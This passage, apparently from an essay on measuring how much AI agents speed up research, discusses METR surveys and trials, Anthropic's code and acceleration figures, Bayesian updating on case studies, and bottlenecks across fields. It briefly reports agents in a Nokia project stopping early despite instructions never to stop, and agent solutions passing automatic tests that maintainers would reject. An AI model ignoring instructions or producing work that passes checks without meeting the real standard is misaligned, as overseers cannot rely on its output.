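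The value figures are still self-reports, and self-reports overstated the gain in METR's first trial. METR asked several versions of the question partly to check whether people were consistent, though consistent answers could still all be too high. The answers were moderately correlated, but two questions that should have given about the same result did not.

The sample may also favour people who like AI. METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. It paid around 70% of participants an average of $200. METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

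METR looked closely at the seven people who reported a value gain of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain. Of the other five, one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, although METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value.

In a different check, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This suggests a substantial benefit, but employers receive much of the value of an employee's work, and some answers exceeded the respondent's entire estimated salary. METR suggests also asking managers in future surveys, since they have to decide whether the tools are worth paying for.

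### The steps AI does not speed up

Substitution can make a speedup look more valuable than it is, but bottlenecks limit the gain even if everyone keeps doing the same work. In the example where coding took half of an eight-hour day, a 4x speedup left one hour of coding and four hours of other work. Doubling the speed of coding again would save half an hour. Cutting the other work by 10% would save almost as much.

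Even if coding took no time, the other four hours would remain, so the speedup would be 2x. Under Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the original work, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − *s*). For a 10x speedup, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of the work. The steps it doesn't speed up might be meetings, waiting for computing time or, in many fields, laboratory experiments.

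The limit strictly applies only if the project needs every step in fixed proportion. Researchers can sometimes work around a slow step, for example by running many cheap simulations to decide which expensive experiment to run. Cunningham calculates how the gain in output from a 5x speedup depends on this flexibility, for tasks that took 10% of a person's time before AI. The gain is 8.7% if the tasks must stay in fixed proportion, 17.5% if the shares of time stay the same, and 40% if the faster work is a fairly good replacement for the rest (an elasticity of substitution of 2).

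### What eight times as much code implies

AI companies are a good place to look for bottlenecks, because their researchers use agents heavily and do most of their work on computers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code without regard to quality.

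Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code would mean for research. Suppose that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI did nothing for the rest of their work. In the standard economic model known as Cobb-Douglas, which has an elasticity of 1,

researcher output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

Eight times as much code and the same amount of other work then gives √8, or 2.83 times as much output.

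Amdahl's law would cap the gain at 2x if research needed code and other work in fixed proportion. Even instant coding would then let researchers do only twice as much of the other work, and they would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code, so Kwa concludes that research at the company can't have such a strict bottleneck, at least if its researchers divide their time sensibly and the new code is as useful as the old.

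The result also depends little on the elasticity. If it were 0.5, researchers would have moved much of their time away from coding, so coding would have to be 23 times faster to explain the eightfold output. The time freed for other work would raise researcher output by 2.75x. If the elasticity were 3, researchers would code almost all day, so coding would need to be only 4.2 times faster, and the gain would be 3.07x. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x.

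The assumptions about the code and the researchers' time matter more. In the simple model, the gain drops below 2x if the amount of *useful* code rose less than fourfold, which would require more than half of the merged code to be padding or add nothing. The gain also drops below 2x if coding took less than a third of researchers' time before AI. Kwa is uncertain about that share but uses 50% throughout.

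Padding could seriously inflate estimates based on the amount of code written. In METR's first trial, ten programmers completed tasks both with and without AI, and Kwa's rough central estimate is that they added 1.83 times as much code when AI was allowed. Adjusting Anthropic's figures by that ratio lowers the increase in code per person from 8x to 4.4x and the gain in researcher output to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa doubts that padding explains most of the increase, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the earlier level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, even though AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period and newer models did not seem much wordier.

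It is harder to rule out that the extra code goes to Cadillac tasks. In a comment on Kwa's analysis, one reader reported that they could test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before. In that case, the extra code has uses, but the number of successful products hardly changes.

Kwa's calculation leaves out help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa's overall estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5x. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion, so this is Kwa's view and not METR's.

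### Has research at Anthropic accelerated?

When Anthropic asked its staff directly in March 2026, their median estimate of the gain in output was higher, at 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines that number strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having technical staff who worked at four times normal speed without AI, in meetings as well as in coding. The post described a gain of that size as very unlikely at the time. In May, METR also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

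Measuring a whole company's progress avoids having to ask employees how productive they feel. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

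The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1x and 2.9x. When models from all developers were included, the estimate was only 1.4x. This difference arises either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which exaggerated the later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

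METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very uncertain about this figure. If that share applies to the increase from 1x to 1.9x, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7x.

Readers can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's, though. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version.

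Doubling the pace of progress would require more than doubling what researchers can do, because progress also depends on computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better models come from more training compute and better methods. If the growth of training compute has not sped up, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI increases only the work, the work must increase by the square of that speedup, or 4x to 9x. Because the easiest improvements run out faster at the new pace, Cotra suggests that the gain by October could be about 10x. Staff using Anthropic's internal models informally reported around 12x.

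This is far above Kwa's 2.5x. The estimates describe different months, and Kwa counted only the effect of coding agents, but the computing power used for experiments could also explain much of the difference. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made researchers faster, the company would have had a strong reason to give them more computing power. Counting that increase lowers AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute had not caused the acceleration, but that does not show how much came from compute for experiments.

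Suppose methods are improving 2.5 times as fast as before, and that researchers' work and computing power for experiments have equal weight in that progress. Without extra computing power, researchers' work would have to increase 6.25x. If computing power also rose to 2.5 times its earlier trend, a 2.5x increase in researchers' work would be enough.

The assessment is still evidence against the strictest forms of the bottleneck argument. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that AI companies have already had roughly a doubling from more research labour without running into a limit on computing power. A limit could still appear later. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

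Even if the index truly doubled, Anthropic's research would not necessarily be twice as valuable. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, scores on many of them are already close to the maximum, and METR is uncertain how closely they track ability in ordinary work. But researchers cannot raise the index by building more dashboards, and it does measure improvement in models, which the company wants.

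### Projects that were out of reach

Task substitution, treated so far as a reason to discount a speedup, can also be the most valuable effect of AI. METR's survey report acknowledges that measures of speed can miss higher-value work that AI has made possible. A speedup measured on old tasks excludes this work because nobody was doing it before.

A historian might want to turn 50,000 handwritten records into a dataset. Doing this by hand would take five years, so the historian would never start. With agents, it takes one month. The speedup on this new task is 60x, while the gain on the historian's old tasks is 1x (no change) if AI doesn't help with them. The value gain depends on how useful the dataset is. If it contributes as much as two years of the historian's ordinary work, the month was 24 times as productive as usual, but if it contributes only as much as two weeks, the month was half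 as productive as usual.

The historian did not do the project by hand, but this shows only that it was worth less than five years of other work, and it could still have been valuable. Cunningham and Whitfill's inference about personal apps is more convincing because few people would expect such an app to be worth months of effort.

Even the five-year limit is sometimes wrong. If grants last three years, the historian might have had to reject the project although it was worth ten years of ordinary work. Completing it in a month would then give a value gain of 120x, twice the speedup. The inequality fails here because the historian wasn't free to choose the most valuable work before AI arrived.

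## What one project can show about others

Even a perfectly measured speedup describes only the project it came from. A department deciding whether to pay for agents needs to know how much faster its own projects would go, and a funder needs to know the same about projects it has not yet seen. Getting from "this project went 13 times faster" to "research goes 13 times faster" takes four assumptions:

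- The project is typical of research projects.
- The researcher is typical of researchers.
- Other people would use the same tools, or equally good ones.
- The researcher would have published the comparison even if it had gone badly.

*External validity* is the extent to which a result found in one setting holds in another. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, distinguish it from *internal validity*, which is whether a result is correct for the kind of cases the study drew on. Counting every researcher hour and checking the baseline improve only internal validity. Degtiar and Rose list four ways a study can differ from the place where someone wants to apply its result: the subjects, setting, treatment and outcome measures. Most of the statistical methods they review correct only for differences between subjects and rely on the assumption that the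 other three don't matter.

### How typical was the ten-day project?

An's SAT project suited agents in several ways. The questions and textbooks were already public, so nobody had to recruit participants or run a laboratory experiment. Most of the work repeated a few operations on about a thousand questions, so an hour spent on a script saved many more. Language models also did the grading. Agents could save less time on Safdar and Saadeldin's image-recognition project, because most of its ten weeks were spent waiting or training networks. It is unclear how many research projects resemble one or the other.

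The researcher, An, was probably unusual too. An already knew the subject and the tools, and the paper describes the skills for directing agents as "not typically part of doctoral training". If that is right, an average doctoral student would not get the same speedup on the first attempt. But expertise can also shrink the gain, because an expert is already quick without AI. This may have happened in METR's first trial. An therefore proposes that several researchers with different skills and working styles repeat the exercise.

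Statisticians who extend a result to a new group normally assume that the group will receive the same treatment as the people in the study. The name of an agent tool doesn't guarantee this, as a drug's name and dose would, because the company can replace the model behind the tool at any time. An also combined coding agents with models from several companies, and a university that restricts where its data may go could not copy that arrangement exactly.

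### Weighting each type of project

If agents help some types of project more than others, the average gain depends on how common each type is. *Reweighting* takes the effect measured for each type and combines the effects in the proportions of the group that someone wants to know about (the target group):

average effect in the target group = *q*₁ × effect₁ + *q*₂ × effect₂ + …,

where *q*₁ is the share of the target group's projects that are of type 1, and so on. In the invented example below, every project would take 1,000 researcher hours without agents.

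| Type of project | Hours with agents | Share of published case studies | Share of a department's projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming with existing data | 100 | 80% | 10% |
| Theory | 500 | 10% | 30% |
| Collecting new data | 800 | 10% | 60% |
| **Average hours with agents** | | **210** | **640** |
| **Speedup** | | **4.8x** | **1.6x** |

The speedup for each kind of work is the same in both columns, but the department gains far less because it does little of the work that agents speed up most. Averaging the three speedups (10x, 2x and 1.25x), weighted by the department's shares, gives 2.35x. This is too high because the projects that agents speed up least take up most of the remaining hours. The correct method is to average the remaining hours first, then divide the original hours by that average.

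Degtiar and Rose give two conditions for reweighting to work. Every type of project in the target group must have had some chance of appearing in the study, and the study must have measured every characteristic that changes the effect and differs between the study and the target group. A single project cannot meet the first condition, because it fills only one row of the table. Suppose the department knows the 100 hours for programming projects, and knows only that agents never slow down the rest. Its average could be anywhere from 10 hours (a 100x speedup) to 910 hours (1.1x).

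According to *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2021), a result that has not been reweighted carries over only if the sample is the whole target group or a random draw from it. Reweighting to the wrong group is no better. *Weight a Minute* (2025) shows this in simulations based on real data, where choosing an unrepresentative target group changed the estimated average effect. A funder that used the mix of published case studies to predict gains for all its grant holders would make the same mistake and expect a gain of 4.8x instead of 1.6x.

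### How much the effect varied in METR's second trial

This matters only if agents speed up some projects more than others. METR's second trial offers some evidence on how much the effect differs between people and tasks. METR deliberately widened the sample for it. The trial's 57 programmers worked on 143 code projects, and the new recruits' projects included some that were smaller, newer and less mature than those in the first trial.

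In a reanalysis of the public data from that trial, AI reduced the time per task by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% (a 1.14x speedup) on tasks where the programmers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% (a 1.05x speedup) on the others. The programmers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even though they misjudged its average effect in the first trial.

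Differences between people were larger. The programmer who gained most saved an estimated 25% of the time, a speedup of 1.33x. The trial had only about 14 tasks per person, too few to trust any individual's average. The analysis therefore uses a statistical model that pulls each person's estimate towards the group average.

These figures are rough. The analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, and gave no margins of error. The analysis also includes only the people and tasks that stayed in the trial. To correct for this, the analyst assumed that half of all tasks and programmers were missing and that their gains were near the top of the observed range. The time saved then rises to about 20%, or a 1.25x speedup. If the missing tasks had gains far beyond anything in the data, as the programmer who avoided 20-hour tasks believed, this correction is much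 too small.

Estimates from other settings vary far more. METR's estimates of speedup, based on the transcripts of seven staff members, ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. If the natural logarithms of such speedups follow a bell curve, that range across seven people suggests a standard deviation of around 0.8 in the logarithm. Some of the spread comes from errors in the estimates and some from real differences between people.

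### What a 13x result should do to an estimate

Bayesian updating shows how far one report of a 13x speedup should change someone's opinion about research in general. It combines what the person believed beforehand (the *prior*) with the new result, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. The calculation works best with the natural logarithm of the speedup, which treats a halving and a doubling as equally large changes. All the values below are illustrative.

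| Quantity | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for the typical project | 2x, standard deviation 0.7 | Two chances in three that the typical speedup is between 1x and 4x |
| Variation between projects | Standard deviation 0.7 | About two thirds of projects are within a factor of 2 of the typical one |
| Measurement error | Standard deviation 0.8 | About two thirds of measurements are within a factor of 2.2 of the truth |

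The measurement error assumed here is not especially pessimistic. METR found disagreements of about this size when it checked its language-model estimates, and An's six-month baseline is a guess about a much longer piece of work.

The weight on the new result is the variance of the prior divided by the total variance, where each variance is the square of a standard deviation:

weight = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.49 + 0.64) = 0.30.

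The estimate moves 30% of the way from ln 2 to ln 13:

0.69 + 0.30 × (2.56 − 0.69) = 1.26.

The estimate for a typical project rises from 2x to 3.5x, since *e*^1.26 is 3.5. The next project's speedup has a 90% chance of being between 0.8x and 16x, so another researcher could still lose time by using agents.

The same assumptions also reduce the estimate for the reported project, from 13x to 6.2x, because a very high figure usually reflects both a fast project and an error that overstates the gain. Even if the 13x were exactly right, the estimate for a typical project would be only 5.1x, because the reported project might be unusual.

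More projects make a bigger difference. The table assumes that each new project is an independent draw from research in general and that the measured speedups have a geometric mean of 13x.

| Projects reported | Estimate for the typical project | 90% range for the typical project | 90% range for the next project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2x | 0.6x to 6.3x | 0.4x to 10x |
| 1 | 3.5x | 1.3x to 9.2x | 0.8x to 16x |
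| 5 | 7.2x | 3.8x to 14x | 1.9x to 27x |
| 20 | 10.7x | 7.4x to 16x | 3.2x to 36x |

With twenty projects, the typical speedup is fairly clear, but a researcher planning one project still faces a wide range of possible speedups. The top of that range would stay about ten times the bottom however many projects people reported, because the projects themselves differ.

Later projects might also show smaller gains. If the reported gain is 13x for the first project and averages 3x for the next four, the estimate for a typical project is 3.2x, with a range of 1.7x to 6.2x. This estimate is slightly lower than the one based on the first project alone, and its range is narrower.

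Twenty reports are much less informative if they share a mistake. If every researcher estimates the baseline by imagining the same laborious way of working, their errors point in the same direction and don't average out. In that case, twenty reports averaging 13x raise the estimate for a typical project only to 4.4x, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 4.5x. One project with a baseline from a different source could be more informative than ten more of the same kind.

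A reader who expects large gains might start with a prior of 4x instead of 2x, and the same report would then raise the estimate to 5.7x. A reader who keeps 2x but is far less sure of it might double the prior's standard deviation to 1.4, which gives 6.6x. A reader who prefers one of the stricter recalculations of An's project, 3.0x, would end up at only 2.3x.

### Which results people publish

The calculation treats the reported project as a random draw, but researchers choose which projects to write up. They are more likely to publish a paper about agents when the agents cut six months of work to ten days than when they gave up on the agents after three days and did the work by hand.

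Suppose the typical speedup is 2x, with the same variation and measurement error as before. About 4% of projects would then appear to go at least 13 times faster, so a few such reports would be unsurprising if hundreds of researchers tried agents. If researchers publish only results above 5x, they will publish about one project in five, and the published speedups will average 9x. More reports selected this way would make readers more confident in the 9x figure, even though the typical speedup is 2x.

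Some people publish case studies without wanting to advertise a gain. Safdar and Saadeldin claimed no cost saving, and Gao and colleagues did not report a speedup. METR's second trial had the opposite selection bias from case studies, because many enthusiasts stayed out. Case studies are therefore probably too favourable on average and that trial too unfavourable, but the true gain isn't necessarily near the middle.

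Companies can also choose which parts of a result to disclose. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment of the company's research pace as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That would be a reason to withhold both strong and weak evidence, so the redactions could shift a reader's impression in either direction. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

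### When the researcher is also the judge

The researcher, An, designed the study, directed the agents, decided how much checking was enough and estimated how long the work would have taken without them. Alzahrani's study of persistent agents also covers the investigator's own work. Even an honest researcher in this position can make a series of small decisions that favour the agents, such as choosing a question they are likely to handle well or calling the work finished when a colleague would have asked for another week. An acknowledges that the AI-drafted grading criteria may also favour the qualities language models are good at detecting.

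Outside judges can be much stricter. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. The software's maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the recent agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests. METR adds that the agents had no human feedback and might have fixed some of the faults with it.

Suppose a researcher finishes ten tasks with agents in 20 hours instead of 100 and reports a speedup of 5x. If an outside judge rejects half of the results and the researcher has to redo each of those tasks by hand, at ten hours each, the total rises to 70 hours and the speedup falls to 1.4x. If the researcher can instead repair each rejected result in three hours, the speedup is 2.9x.

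Researchers could avoid much of this bias without running a trial. They could list the next ten projects they plan to do with agents before starting any, then report all ten, including those they abandon. A colleague who doesn't know the outcome could estimate how long each project would take without AI, and another could decide when the work is good enough.

### What a single case can establish

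Researchers who defend case studies argue that generalising by counting cases is only one way to learn from them. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. A single success proves that something is possible, and a closely observed case can reveal a mechanism that averages would not show.

Several claims about agents are of this kind. An's project shows that one person with agents can turn a collection of PDF files into an analysed comparison of about two thousand new questions in 80 recorded hours. The five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* show that agents can produce a paper without research advice along the way. In one of those runs, scrambled data gave effects as large as the real data did, which refutes the idea that a paper is sound if its numbers can be reproduced. These findings hold without a random sample, but they don't show how often the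 same thing would happen elsewhere.

Showing that a 13x speedup is possible doesn't show that research goes 13 times faster on average, because the typical speedup could still be 1.5x.

The explanation for one project's result can apply to other projects even if the size of the productivity gain does not. The methodologist Robert Yin calls this *analytic generalisation*. The researcher first shows how the findings bear on a theory and then applies the theory to similar situations, according to a summary by BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. For example, Safdar and Saadeldin's image recognition project supports the theory that faster agents hardly shorten a project when most of its time is spent waiting for something other than the agents. The theory also applies in a field as different as cell biology, when a researcher is waiting for cells to grow.

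Yin advises collecting evidence on rival explanations and adding cases. In the same project, the researchers made three changes at once when the agent got stuck. The case therefore supports the theory that a stuck agent benefits from human direction, but it does not support the narrower claim that access to published papers helped. A second project that changed only one of the three could separate these explanations.

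A well-chosen case can be especially informative if its result was unlikely. An occupational clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents damage workers' brains examined one workplace that followed every safety rule, because damage there would make damage at more careless firms very likely. A similar test of agents would use a project with messy data, an inexperienced user and results that are hard to check. A large speedup there would be a good reason to expect one in easier projects.

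An's project was closer to an easy case for AI, with public data, repetitive work and a skilled user. Its success is weak evidence about harder projects, though a failure would have been strong evidence against large gains. METR's first trial was a hard case, because its programmers knew their large, complex projects very well. Their slowdown refutes the claim that AI always speeds up skilled people, but it is poor evidence that AI slows down a scientist who writes code once a month. These judgments about which cases are easy or hard are guesses.

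It is much easier for researchers to learn whether they should keep using agents themselves than whether agents would help others. Doctors sometimes test a drug on a single patient by alternating it with a placebo in random order, which shows whether the drug works for that patient. Researchers can similarly flip a coin to decide which tasks to give to agents, which tests whether agents help with their own work. The result may be useless to a colleague, and it can guide the researcher's future decisions only if it still holds for next year's tasks and tools.

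### How quickly results age

A comparison can also become outdated, even if it was correct and typical when it was made. METR tracks progress with the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

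METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more certain than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time too.

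Forecasts have gone out of date as quickly as results. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model.

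An finished the SAT project in February 2026. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grew nearly sixfold by late November, so the 13x speedup may well understate what the same researcher could now achieve on the same project. The speedup would have grown less than the time horizon, though. If better agents halved the 42 hours of pipeline engineering, the total would fall from 80 hours to 59 and the speedup would rise to 18x, or to 27x if they removed those hours entirely. If the total also includes 107 hours of human rating, removing all the pipeline engineering lowers it only from 187 hours to 145.

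METR's two trials fit this pattern, though they are weak evidence. The measured speedup was 0.84x for the whole group in the first trial and 1.22x in the second for the ten programmers who took part in both, an increase of about 45%. Over the same period, the longest time horizon grew from about one hour to about five. The 1.22x figure is probably too low, but the true speedup would have to be several times higher to have kept pace with the time horizon.

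Progress has also been uneven. METR's latest tests included work that depends on judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but a comparison from early 2026 has probably become outdated faster for work that a program can check than for work in which a person has to decide which question is worth asking.

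## How gains differ between fields and kinds of problem

AI models have solved open problems in mathematics, but they have not accelerated drug discovery or experimental biology to anything like the same extent, according to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. It doesn't help much to call some fields more complex than others, since few subjects are more complex than number theory. Four features of the work explain more, and researchers can measure all of them:

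- **Cost of checking:** the hours a person needs to check a result, divided by the hours needed to produce it by hand.
- **Unwritten knowledge:** the share of the researcher's corrections that supply facts or rules missing from every file the agent can read.
- **Physical work:** the share of the hours without AI that people spend away from a computer, for example in a laboratory.
- **Clarity of success:** how often two experts, judging separately, agree on whether a result is good enough.

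The invented 40-hour analysis from earlier shows how each feature changes researcher hours. After set-up, it took the researcher 24 hours with agents: 3 giving instructions, 1 waiting, 6 checking, 4 making repairs and 10 doing the research that agents didn't take over.

| Change to the project | Hours without AI | Hours with agents | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 24 | 1.67x |
| A program does most of the checking, leaving 1 hour | 40 | 19 | 2.1x |
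| Unwritten rules double the time for instructions and repair | 40 | 31 | 1.29x |
| The project also needs 20 hours in a laboratory | 60 | 44 | 1.36x |
| The researcher rejects the first result and the agents start again | 40 | 38 | 1.05x |

The last row assumes that someone working by hand would get it right the first time. If success is so unclear that a person would also have to start again, the agents lose less of their advantage.

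### Two kinds of error in a systematic review

Some errors take much less time to find than others. AgentSLR, the automated system in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, sorts thousands of articles about a disease and extracts data from the relevant ones. An expert can usually reject an irrelevant article in the final set quickly, but to find a relevant article that the system wrongly rejected, someone has to search through all the rejected ones. An average review starts with 9,132 abstracts and keeps 1,102 articles for full reading. Checking the other 8,030 abstracts at 45 seconds each would take 100 hours, almost as long as the 114 hours needed to screen all 9,132 by hand.

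The figure of 385 hours of human work, compared with 20 hours of runtime, is based on one research associate's estimates of 45 seconds for an abstract, four minutes for a full article and half an hour to extract the data. It counts each article once, although the epidemiologists have two people screen every article. Counting both screeners raises the human baseline to 573 hours, which favours the AI.

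The system kept 81% of the relevant articles when it ran fully automatically. When people screened the abstracts and the system screened the full articles, it kept 92%, partly because the same reviewers had provided the reference answers. If one person screens the abstracts and spends ten minutes checking the data from each of the 395 articles that reach extraction, the review takes 180 researcher hours, a speedup of 2.1x. With two screeners in both versions, the speedup is 1.9x.

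A reviewer would still need to check the extracted data. Six epidemiologists examined a sample and judged that only 40% of the transmission models and 66% of the disease parameters the system had extracted were relevant. About 80% of the details in the relevant items were correct. The epidemiologists found the irrelevant items easy to spot and thought the output was a useful starting point.

A review team can also spend money to save hours. When the system skipped the abstracts and read every full article, it kept 89% of the relevant ones without any human screening. Converting all the articles to text cost $303 instead of $37, a small price for avoiding 114 hours of work. However, this version also let in more irrelevant articles, which people would have to remove later.

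### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can leave much more of the checking to proof software such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but this can take an hour when reading the whole proof would take weeks.

An agent that usually fails can still be worth using if its answers are quick to check. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That is a success rate of about 9%, including partial progress. By the earlier rule for delegation, using the model at this success rate saves time if instructing it and checking its answer take less than 9% of the time a person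 would need to solve the problem. A prompt and an automatic check easily meet that condition when the problem would take a mathematician months. For problems that nobody had solved, a speedup can't be calculated because there is no human time to compare against.

The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. That leaves around 400 for people to read. If each takes a specialist 20 hours, checking them all would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. OpenAI can do some of this itself, but other mathematicians who want to build on a result must either check it or trust someone who has. A log of OpenAI's hours would leave out the time those mathematicians and the journals' referees spend.

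Some of this checking is urgent. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error a day after releasing them (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Proof software would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

Referees also check human proofs, usually without pay, so only the additional reading should be subtracted from AI's productivity gains. But the number of mathematicians able to do that reading has not grown with the number of manuscripts. Leaving a paper unread saves their time, but the paper then doesn't contribute much.

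### What the agents did not know

Engineers at telecoms companies record faults in reports called tickets, and they can often fix a new fault faster if they find an earlier one with the same cause. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) describes an attempt at Nokia Bell Labs to have agents design a better search model for about 250,000 tickets. A program could score each design by how often it ranked the right document first, so checking was easy and success was clear. However, the tickets were full of jargon, and many left out details that the engineers knew.

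The best model designed by agents ranked the right document first in 34.3% of searches, compared with 38.0% for the best model built by people. The gap was wider when the right document only had to be among the first ten (63.0% against 78.3%). The project with agents took ten weeks and the human one took about ten months, a speedup of 4.3x in elapsed time. Because the agents' model was less accurate, a fairer comparison would use the time people needed to reach 34.3%, which may have been much less than ten months. The agents also started with data, code and tests that people had prepared, and Min and colleagues warn that the comparison is not controlled.

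No researcher hours are reported for either project. One person working full-time for ten weeks on the project that used agents would have spent 400 hours, although the experiments behind the best model needed only about a week of computing. Some of the human time went on "babysitting" the agents, which stopped early despite instructions never to stop, repeated old experiments and left much of the computers' memory unused. A short script that kept restarting the agent fixed the early stopping.

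The agents' choice of experiments was harder to fix. The best human design combined several models, reordered their results and trained them on additional generated data. In some runs, the agents had instructions that drew on the engineers' knowledge and described all three techniques, but no agent tried any of them. The agents mostly adjusted settings, for example by raising the maximum document length from 256 to 384 units of text without checking how long the documents were.

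Instructions for an agent take less work when they draw on widely documented knowledge, such as good programming practice, than when they depend on the habits of one company's engineers. In the Niskanen Center's *Can AI Vibe Research Replace Social Science?*, a researcher who used Claude Code says the prompting took less work than doing the project would have. Claude wrote the instructions, and telling it to test everything almost eliminated the errors that had stopped its code from running.

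### When experiments set the pace

A biologist who uses AI to predict what a protein does still has to make the protein and test it in a living system. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that laboratory automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories are also expensive. About 44% of the scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments.

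AI could still greatly speed up laboratory work by helping researchers choose better experiments. Suppose each test of a new molecule takes 30 hours and one in 20 succeeds, so a success takes 600 hours on average. If AI predictions raise the success rate to one in five, the average falls to 150 hours, a 4x speedup, even though each test takes as long as before. A laboratory that measured progress by the number of new hypotheses would miss this gain.

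Psychology experiments are easier to automate because many of them run online. In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) tested a system built by the company Explore Science on three studies of visual memory and mental imagery. The agents proposed the hypotheses, planned the methods, wrote code to set up recruitment, analysed the data and wrote the papers. Each study took an average of 17 hours of runtime and $114 in model charges, excluding data collection. People can need "weeks to months", but this is a general estimate, since no human team did the same studies.

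Wehr and colleagues also do not count the hours people spent. People supplied the tasks for participants, secured ethics approval, checked the recruitment settings and launched the experiment by hand. Two experimenters monitored the data collection, and people later chose which versions of the figures to use. Human experts who read the finished papers praised the data screening and statistics, but found misrepresented theories and, in one paper, participant numbers that differed between sections. Someone would have to correct these mistakes before publication.

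The supply of participants limited the research more than the agents' speed did. Paying the 288 participants in the only experiment cost about $4,500, 13 times the model charges for all three studies. The second and third studies reused data from that experiment. The agents had calculated that the third study needed 566 participants, but only 277 people had provided usable data.

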